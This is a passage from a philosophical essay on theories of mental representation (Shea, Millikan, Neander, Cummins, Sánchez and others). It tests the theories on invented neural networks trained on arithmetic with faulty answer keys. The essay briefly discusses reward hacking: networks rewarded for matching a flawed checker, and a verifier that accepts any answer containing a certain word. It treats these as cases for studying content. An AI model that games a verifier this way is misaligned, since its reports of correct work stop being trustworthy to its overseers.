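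This demand seems too strong, because it would exclude a simple network that reliably uses an accurate number structure just for lacking a component it doesn't need. Mamak and Miłkowski could reply that sensitivity to whether information is correct is what separates representation from computation. They object to the more liberal forms of teleosemantics because those allow a system to contain "junk representations", whose content it can't respond to.

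### Content from what the user needs

Millikan divides a system into a producer, which makes signs, and a consumer, which acts on them. A sign's content is the condition that explains how consumers succeeded when they acted on signs of that kind. She also requires a rule that maps signs to conditions, so that, for example, rotating a bee dance by 20 degrees corresponds to rotating the direction of the nectar by 20 degrees.

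If we treat the readout as the consumer, her verdicts resemble Shea's. The subtracting network's readout succeeds because the state it receives corresponds to the true sum, so the 42-state represents 42. The column-adding network's readout succeeds when it receives the listed answer, so its state represents 32. The plain adding network's readout has earned rewards when the number it received was in the key, so the state represents that the listed answer is 42, which is false for 27 + 15. The bypassing network's state has no consumer and so no content. The network trained without carries misrepresents the sum as 32, although, as on Shea's theory, this verdict is open to doubt about what the network's verifier rewarded.

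It is less clear what the mapping requirement contributes. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that it does no independent work. Suppose a theory of content has already paired each sign with its own condition, by some function *I*. Take any operation *f* that turns one sign into another. We can always define a matching operation *g* on the conditions:

*g*(*y*) = *I*(*f*(*I*⁻¹(*y*))).

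To apply *g* to a condition *y*, we find the sign paired with *y*, apply *f* to that sign, and take the condition paired with the result. *g* mirrors *f* by construction, so any one-to-one assignment of contents, however arbitrary, satisfies the requirement.

Shea illustrates this with an invented bee dance. One to five waggles send bees 300, 150, 100, 75 and 60 metres respectively, so the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. Suppose instead that bees had responded by flying 75, 300, 60, 150 and 100 metres, and had found nectar at those distances. On Millikan's theory, those distances would then be the contents of the dances. Millikan accepts this because she allows mappings to be as bizarre as we like. So the bees' responses and their past success determine the mapping, and the existence of a mapping explains nothing further.

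In her review of Cummins, Millikan had put more weight on the mapping. Much about a bee dance is arbitrary, including the use of an angle to show direction. But she wrote that it isn't arbitrary that the whole set of dances can map one-to-one onto possible locations while preserving certain relations. Shea's construction shows that some relations are preserved however we pair dances with locations, so the existence of such a mapping can't explain why the bees succeed.

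The regular dance has one advantage over the scrambled one, which is that its general rule also covers dances no bee has performed. The scrambled dance has only a list of five responses, which gives no content to a sixth dance. Shea attributes this difference to the bees' systematic way of responding. The same difference matters for the plain adding network's states for sums from 190 to 198, which have never led to a reward. If the readout follows a general rule, Millikan can extend it to those states, but if the readout stores a separate response for each state, they have no content without a past success.

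Shea allows that structure can be relevant to content. He suggests that a match between natural relations can be a resource in its own right, which is an early version of the idea of exploited correspondence in his later book.

### Content limited to what a system can tell apart

Karen Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Certain cells in a toad's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, whether they are insects or pieces of card. Neander therefore holds that the cells represent something small, dark and moving, whereas Millikan would say they represent food.

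Neander supplements this causal theory with second-order similarity, in which similarities among internal states mirror similarities among the things they represent. This helps the theory explain the content of states that have never been caused by what they represent. For example, a person's internal state could represent a shade of blue they have never seen, because the state fits between their states for a lighter and a darker shade.

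Numbers don't cause internal states, so we have to adapt Neander's theory by asking which written problems produce the same state in a network. The plain adding network produces the same state for 27 + 15 and 30 + 12. For problems with the same true sum, the state is also the same whether the listed answer is 32 or 42. The state therefore correctly represents the sum as 42, even though the network earns nothing. This verdict differs from Millikan's and from the one that Shea's priorities favour.

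Neander's theory also leads to a different verdict on the network trained without carries, which treats 27 + 15 like 20 + 12. On this theory, the network's state represents the carry-free sum, which is 32, so the network gives a wrong answer without misrepresenting anything. Similarly, a toad that snaps at a piece of card correctly represents something small, dark and moving, but gets no food.

The subtracting network correctly represents 42, and the column-adding network correctly represents the carry-free sum 32. The bypassing network's state probably has no content, because an unused state is unlikely to have acquired a function. The state might have a function if the network relied on it earlier in training.

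Critics can object that this leaves too little room for error, since we want to say that the toad failed because it mistook card for food. Neander answers that scientists explain the toad's snapping by the size, shape and motion its cells detect. The toad then fails to get food because the object in front of it was card, and its cells can still misrepresent if they malfunction.

That answer is good for cells early in a visual system but less convincing for a network that learns a new rule, because whatever rule the network learns tends to become the rule it represents correctly. Only a slip such as noise in the number states would count as misrepresentation. We would say nearly the same if structure alone fixed content, although Neander reaches this conclusion through causes and functions.

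### Success alone when the reward is faulty

Some theories drop the structural condition. In the chapter *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau discusses vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the leopard alarm call. The call is true exactly when this response helps them survive. Similarly, in Mark Bickhard's theory, as Gładziejewski describes it, an internal state that makes an action available represents the conditions the action needs to succeed.

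If reward takes the place of survival, a state that makes the addition network answer 32 to 27 + 15 is true under the carry-dropping key. The reward can't be faulty by the network's own standard, because it defines that standard. The theory still allows that the key is wrong about arithmetic, but that error is in the key, not in the network.

This verdict is reasonable for the column-adding network but looks odder for the plain adding network. Bickhard sees it as an advantage of his theory that a system can detect its own misrepresentations by noticing that its actions fail. The plain adding network would detect an error exactly when its sum was right and the key's was wrong. That detection is accurate only if the network's state was about the key.

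Other faulty verifiers pose a harder problem. One that Egashira and colleagues tested accepted any response containing a certain word. A state that makes a model produce this word would then be true whatever the problem, so it would have no arithmetical content. Under random rewards, the state behind an answer would be true whenever that answer happened to be rewarded, although nothing in the model responds to chance. Defenders can exclude random rewards because such rewards don't systematically favour any answer, but they can't exclude the verifier that accepts the special word for that reason.

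Success determines little about states that act together. In the subtracting network, the 42-state leads to different answers depending on the carry signal, so it has no success condition of its own. On Shea's theory, the way the network combines its states for 27 and 15 counts against reading the result as 32, but someone who looks only at success can't use that evidence. In the bypassing network, the theory implies that the route that produces the answers has content and the unused 42-state has none. The network trained without carries has a false state, because an adding program would reject 32.

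Gładziejewski also doubts that guiding action is enough to make a state a representation, since the frog's fly-detecting cells could be mere relays between a stimulus and a snap. Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg, who defend another action-based theory, reply that the cells' links to flies and to accurate snaps can both fail. The cells sometimes fire at bits of paper, and after surgery on one side of the brain, a frog snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski answers that we can reverse the connections of a light switch too, and nobody would call the switch a representation.

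### Differences about content and differences in wording

Some of these disagreements are only differences in terminology. In the plain adding network, Cummins would say that the state's content is 42 and its target is 32, while Millikan would say that the state has the false content that the listed answer is 42. But Cummins also thinks that applying a representation to a target has its own content, namely that the two match. Millikan points out that this is what she calls the content of the sign, so they are describing the same error.

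Only Cummins says that the bypassing network's unused state represents anything, so the disagreement about that network is about content. The disagreement with Neander is also about content, since she finds no misrepresentation where the others find a false state or a missed target.

The table gives the verdicts on the state that each network forms for 27 + 15, assuming that reward sets the standard of success and that an adding program checked the network trained without carries. It leaves out the subtracting and column-adding networks, where most of the theories agree that the states correctly represent 42 and 32. The exceptions are Mamak and Miłkowski's theory, which requires a check, and success alone, which doesn't determine what the subtracting network's state represents.

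| Theory | Plain adding network | Bypassing network | Network trained without carries | Difference from Shea's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shea | Probably "the listed answer is 42": false | No content | "The sum is 32": false | |
| Cummins | Content 42, target 32: error | Content 42, no target | Content 32, target 42: error | Content of unused states; otherwise wording |
| Gładziejewski and Miłkowski | Inaccurate model of the key | Not a representation | Inaccurate model of addition | Mostly wording |
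| Mamak and Miłkowski | No representation without a check | No representation without a check | No representation without a check | Whether there is content at all |
| Millikan | "The listed answer is 42": false | No content | "The sum is 32": false | None in these cases |
| Neander | "The sum is 42": true | Probably no content | "The carry-free sum is 32": true | Content, and whether there is an error |
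| Success alone | "The verifier rewards 42": false | No content | "The verifier rewards 32": false | Mostly wording in these cases |

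## Whether structure and success each do separate work

Shea and Millikan agree about the addition networks, although only Shea requires the system to exploit a relation between its states and the world, either a correlation or a structural correspondence. If the verdicts are the same without this condition, it may add nothing to his theory. Shea made a similar complaint about Millikan's mapping requirement, and Nicolás Sánchez makes one about Shea's theory in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history* (2024).

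### Sánchez's test

A hybrid theory is supposed to need both of its factors, and Sánchez tests this with two conditions. One factor alone must leave a state's content unsettled, and adding the other must settle it. The theory fails if either condition is not met.

Shea's two factors are exploitable relations and stabilization. For lack of space, Sánchez discusses only correlations, but says in a footnote that parallel points apply to structure.

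One of his cases is the analogue magnitude system, a part of the brain that responds to how many items there are, whether they are dots or tones. Suppose experimenters pay people to report the number of dots by pressing a button that many times, and the number of tones by moving a slider. The system might represent the number of objects on some trials and the number of tones on others, or it might just represent number on all of them. Shea prefers number, partly because the same brain area is active in both tasks. Sánchez objects that this reason has nothing to do with reward. We could treat the two tasks as one task, reporting the number of items, only if we had already decided that the system represents the same thing in both. The correlation would then determine the content without any help from the task.

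Elsewhere Shea starts from the task, as when he infers that an animal rewarded for choosing the more numerous collection represents number. Sánchez replies that this description of the task already specifies number as the content, so the correlation plays no part in determining it.

This circularity is easier to avoid with a single answer key. We can find out what the key rewards without looking inside the network, by changing the entry for 27 + 15 from 32 to 33 and seeing which answer earns the reward. But the circularity returns if the network also judges whether sums are greater than 40 and a different verifier checks those judgments. Whether the network then has one arithmetical task or two may depend on whether its number states have the same content when it adds and when it makes these judgments.

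Sánchez's other argument concerns a swamp system, a chance duplicate of an animal. Shea says that it has exploitable relations to its surroundings but no content until it acquires a history. Sánchez thinks that a hybrid theory needs these relations to give the system's states partial content, because full content would make history unnecessary and no content would leave history to supply all of it. Suppose the relations give one state the content *red spherical object or apple*. Feedback then reinforces catching, so that a miss counts as a failure. But this makes the system a catcher of red spherical objects or apples, so the disjunction remains.

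This argument depends on an example in which the red spheres and the apples are always the same objects. If some of the spheres were rubber balls, only the apples would feed the animal, and feedback could favour *apple*. Sánchez himself insists that evolving to catch flies and evolving to catch anything worth eating are different histories with different results. So stabilization can remove a disjunction if the history includes cases in which only one of the alternatives applies. With the carry-dropping key, such a case arises whenever there is a carry, but training without carries includes none.

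### Robustness with or without history

Sánchez also doubts that the two conditions on a task function, robustness and stabilization, work together. Robustness is supposed to exclude systems whose behaviour we can explain just as well without mentioning representation. On a weak reading, every outcome that natural selection has stabilized is robust, so the condition excludes nothing.

Shea's example of a plant that closes its flowers at night suggests a stronger reading of robustness. If the plant responds only to temperature, closing the flowers is not a task function. If it also responds to light, it has two ways of detecting the evening, and closing them is a task function. On this reading, robustness does exclude some cases. But we can establish that the plant has both ways of detecting the evening by examining it, so Sánchez concludes that its history is no longer needed.

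In a personal communication that Sánchez reports, Shea replies that robustness and stabilization are independent concepts connected by laws of nature, and that robustness is a matter of degree. Sánchez answers that Shea needs a way to tell whether robustness is present. He adds that even if natural selection produced every robust system, we can show that a system is robust without mentioning selection.

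That last point is true, but it doesn't remove the need for history. Shea's imaginary system always reaches slightly wide of a moving object. However many channels it had for detecting the object, we still couldn't tell from its architecture whether missing was a success or a failure.

On the strong reading, an addition network that receives problems only as digits has one channel, so it might have no task functions and its states might have no content. If it could also receive problems in words, such as "twenty-seven plus fifteen", it might have task functions. It is hard to see why the content of its 42-state should depend on whether it can also receive words.

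### What the conflict cases add

In Sánchez's cases, structure and reward never favour different contents, so it is hard to tell which one determines the content. Conflict cases let us keep one the same and vary the other. If reward always determined the content, structure could only select among the contents that reward allowed, whereas if structure always did, reward would only determine which outcomes count as successes and which as failures.

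The subtracting and column-adding networks have the same answer key, give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Yet on Shea's theory, the state formed for 27 + 15 represents 42 in the subtracting network and 32 in the column-adding one. The internal organization of each network determines which number the state represents, because the rewards alone are compatible with either.

We can also vary the reward while keeping the organization the same. The column-adding network and the network trained without carries could have identical weights, with a state that stands for 32 in both. In the network trained without carries, that state is correct because the carry-dropping key lists 32 as the answer. If an adding program checked the column-adding network's answers, the same state is probably incorrect there, because the sum is 42. So changing the reward changes the standard for correctness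 but not the number represented.

These verdicts suggest that the internal organization determines which number a state stands for, and reward determines what that number has to match. Each determines something the other does not, so the theory passes Sánchez's test in these cases.

Shea describes a similar division in his reply to three reviewers of his book. Over time, stabilization favours systems that produce an outcome robustly. One way to do so is to calculate with internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, but there are others. A frog can still wipe irritants off various parts of its body after an experimenter has destroyed its brain. Shea says if it does this through a collection of direct reflexes, it achieves a robust outcome without representations. So we can't infer from the outcome how the system produced it, just as we can't use the rewards to distinguish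 the subtracting network from the bypassing one.

But the two factors don't have equal influence. The bypassing network's number states match the true sums perfectly and still have no content, because the network's success doesn't depend on them. In the plain adding network, the processing supports the content *the sum is 42* and the reward supports *the listed answer is 42*. Shea's priorities give the listed answer. His verdicts are therefore closer to the pattern in which reward limits the possible contents and structure selects among them. Structure isn't redundant, since the rewards often allow more than one content.

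A more serious worry is whether structural correspondence or processing in general supports the claim about what the state represents. In his reply to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, Shea distinguishes two things that people call structure: the pattern of steps in a computation, and a relation between representations that itself represents something, as co-activation between place cells represents closeness. The argument that the subtracting network's state represents 42 relies mainly on the computation, because the readout subtracts ten when there is a carry. If the readout instead stored a separate response for each combination of number state and carry signal, the state would still correlate with the true sum, and interpreting it as 42 would still make sense of the steps. The distances and angles between the number states would add nothing to the argument.

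Structural correspondence has a clearer role of its own when there is no correlation to explain what a state represents. The silent place cell represents a location only through its relations to other cells, so Sánchez's points about correlation don't directly apply to it. None of the invented addition networks has a comparable state. Even a state that first occurs on 27 + 15 is covered by the general correlation between the network's states and sums, much as a new bee dance is covered by the correlation between dances and nectar. The conflict cases therefore show that reward alone is not enough, but they give less support to structural correspondence in particular.

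A defender of teleosemantics could also say that history alone determines content, if we describe it in enough detail. Shea himself says that when a rat finds food, the feedback reinforces the whole system of computation and behaviour. Training therefore stabilized different computations in the subtracting and column-adding networks, even though it rewarded the same answers. Sánchez similarly suspects that if stabilization can pick out the right content from several candidates, correlation isn't needed to supply them. If so, Shea's theory would be another version of teleosemantics. We would still reach the same verdicts on the networks, and we would still have to look inside the networks to do so.

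In *Content without Function* (2021), Robert Rupert doubts that content needs success. He argues that cognitive science explains why people's behaviour differs from what a null hypothesis predicts, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. Delusions, for example, need representational explanations, although it is unclear what would count as success. Shea replies that delusions disrupt people's lives, so they are cases in which misrepresentation explains failure.

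Rupert also considers defending Shea by saying that the mathematical function a system computes determines which outputs are correct. This would give addition networks a standard of correctness, but it would make reward irrelevant to that standard. For example, a network that computes carry-free sums would be correct to answer 32 when given 27 + 15, even if an adding program had checked its answers during training.

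### "Adds" or "satisfies the checker"

If reward sets the task, there has to be a fact about which task it sets. Egan objects that we favour some contents because they give simpler explanations, and extends this objection to structural correspondences. The objection also applies to the choice of task. Egan points out that nutritious objects explain the frog's success more simply only because we have already described its task as getting nutrients. Similarly, "adds" is the simpler explanation if we ask how the plain adding network does arithmetic, and "satisfies the checker" is simpler if we ask why it earns rewards.

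Shea replies that the causes of stabilization settle the content, and he illustrates this with a navigating rat. Suppose one of the rat's place cells fires when it is at a location L, and the rat sets off from there and finds food. The firing may also correlate with a black dot on the floor at L, or with the angles between objects visible from L. But the rat got the food because it was at L, and the dot and the angles matter only because they make it likely that the rat is there.

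Shea accepts that the direct explanation is also easier to follow, but denies that this is why it gives the content. He compares content to the length of a text. Longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but a text's length depends on how many words it has, not on how hard it is to explain. He adds that even if causal relations in biology did depend on the observer, content would be no more dependent on interests than other properties that special sciences study.

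In the plain adding network, the digits of the problem are like the black dot, because they affected the reward only through their link to the stored answer. So when there is only one answer key, Shea's reply supports "satisfies the checker" as the content, if that phrase means giving the answer listed in the key.

The reply is less decisive if the network was trained on true sums before the faulty key, because each stage of training then explains a different part of the network's behavior. We would have to choose which part to explain, or accept that the state has a content relative to each task function and that there is no single answer to whether the state is correct.

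Sánchez raises a related worry about how Shea identifies tasks. In the experiment with monkeys and coloured moving dots, Shea takes the reward to depend on colour in the display because the experimenters set up the task in those terms. Sánchez thinks Shea is borrowing the scientists' description, when a theory of content is supposed to justify such descriptions. Similarly, in machine learning, the fact that developers call a program a maths verifier does not establish that the networks it trains have the task of doing maths. To establish that, we would have to change the answers and the key and see what the reward depends on.

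Egan's further claim that content is only a convenient gloss doesn't apply to vehicles. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies describe Egan's 2025 book as combining realism about vehicles with a pragmatic view of content. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan accepts that provisionally assigning a content can help researchers discover a vehicle, but denies that this makes the content essential to the vehicle. On this view, labelling a state "42" could help researchers find the number helix without the state having 42 as its content.

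Shea answers that correlations can sometimes explain how a system produces an outcome, but not why the outcome counts as a success. To explain the plain adding network's success, we need its history of reward as well as the match between its states and the sums. Egan could accept this history as another causal fact and still say that calling the result "content" adds nothing. Shea would then regard the remaining dispute as only about the word "representation".

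### Whether structural representations are a distinct kind

The philosopher William Ramsey's job description challenge is to explain what a state does that makes it function as a representation, rather than merely as a cause. Structural representations seem to meet this challenge because they work like maps, whereas simple detectors seem to fail it. Marco Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021) that structural representations and detectors can't be separated in this way.

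Facchin tests Gładziejewski's account, which sets four conditions for representation. The state must be structurally similar to its target, the system must use this similarity to guide action, the state must be able to work without contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect errors. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim that a thermostat doesn't need the similarity, but Facchin replies that the order of its states still has to match the order of the room's temperatures. If the room goes from 17°C to 20°C and then to 18°C, the thermostat's metal strip must go through the corresponding states in the same order, or the thermostat will malfunction.

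This reply is weak against Shea, who requires processing that is sensitive to a relation between states. The thermostat malfunctions because the strip is in the wrong state for the current temperature, and no part of the thermostat has to respond to the relation between earlier and later states.

Facchin also imagines a smoke alarm in a building where fires leave heavy, toxic smoke near the floor. The detector is on the ceiling and can't sense this smoke. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces both more charge and more heavy smoke, so the charge matches the amount of heavy smoke even though the capacitor has no contact with it. The engineer then adds a timer and a heat sensor that turn off the alarm if the sensor detects no heat, so the device can correct false alarms. Facchin argues that the capacitor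 now meets all four conditions but still works only as a battery.

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations* (2024), traces part of the disagreement to different ideas of what it is to use a structure. Artiga distinguishes five definitions, each more demanding than the one before:

- The system uses individual states that match things in the world.
- It also uses relations between those states.
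- Some component responds to those relations, as Shea requires.
- The system performs several mathematical operations on the states.
- It can use them offline, when current input is not driving the process.

Simple detectors meet the least demanding definition. Shea's definition excludes many of them but still covers some fairly simple mechanisms. According to one hypothesis, for example, the brain registers that yellowness and roundness belong to the same object when the neurons for each fire in synchrony. Other neurons respond to this synchrony, so the relation between the states has an effect of its own.

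An addition network that combines angles would meet Shea's definition. If it also compared sums with 40, it might meet the next one. Even then, it would not meet the definition that requires offline use, because it calculates only when someone gives it a problem.

Artiga sees a difficulty for the view that using structure is what makes these states such clear examples of representation. The undemanding definitions include detectors, which few people regard as clear examples. Under the demanding ones, the added features, rather than the use of structure, may explain why the examples are clear. A rat that plans a route to a place it can't see is a convincing case, perhaps because it plans offline. The added features can also occur separately, so a definition that combines them may not pick out a natural kind.

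Even if Artiga is right, much of the conflict between structure and reward remains. Artiga accepts that structural correspondences help to explain success and sets aside theories of content. Moving the 42-state would still change the subtracting network's answer but not the bypassing network's. If Artiga is right, though, we could no longer assume that a state's place in a structure makes it a better example of a representation than a detector is, so we could not use that assumption to favor the content based on structure when reward supports a different one.

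Facchin's conclusion is also compatible with number states being representations of another kind. A system that computes a mathematical function may need states that stand for the function's inputs and outputs. These states can be arbitrary symbols that don't resemble anything, and Facchin doesn't deny that they meet the job description challenge. A network's states for 27, 15 and 42 are natural candidates, and the conflict would then be about which function the network computes at each stage.

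If states of that kind failed the challenge too, no state in either network would represent 42 or 32. Researchers could still find that a network forms a state at the point for 42 and then answers 32, but the state would represent neither number, so structure and reward could not give it conflicting content.
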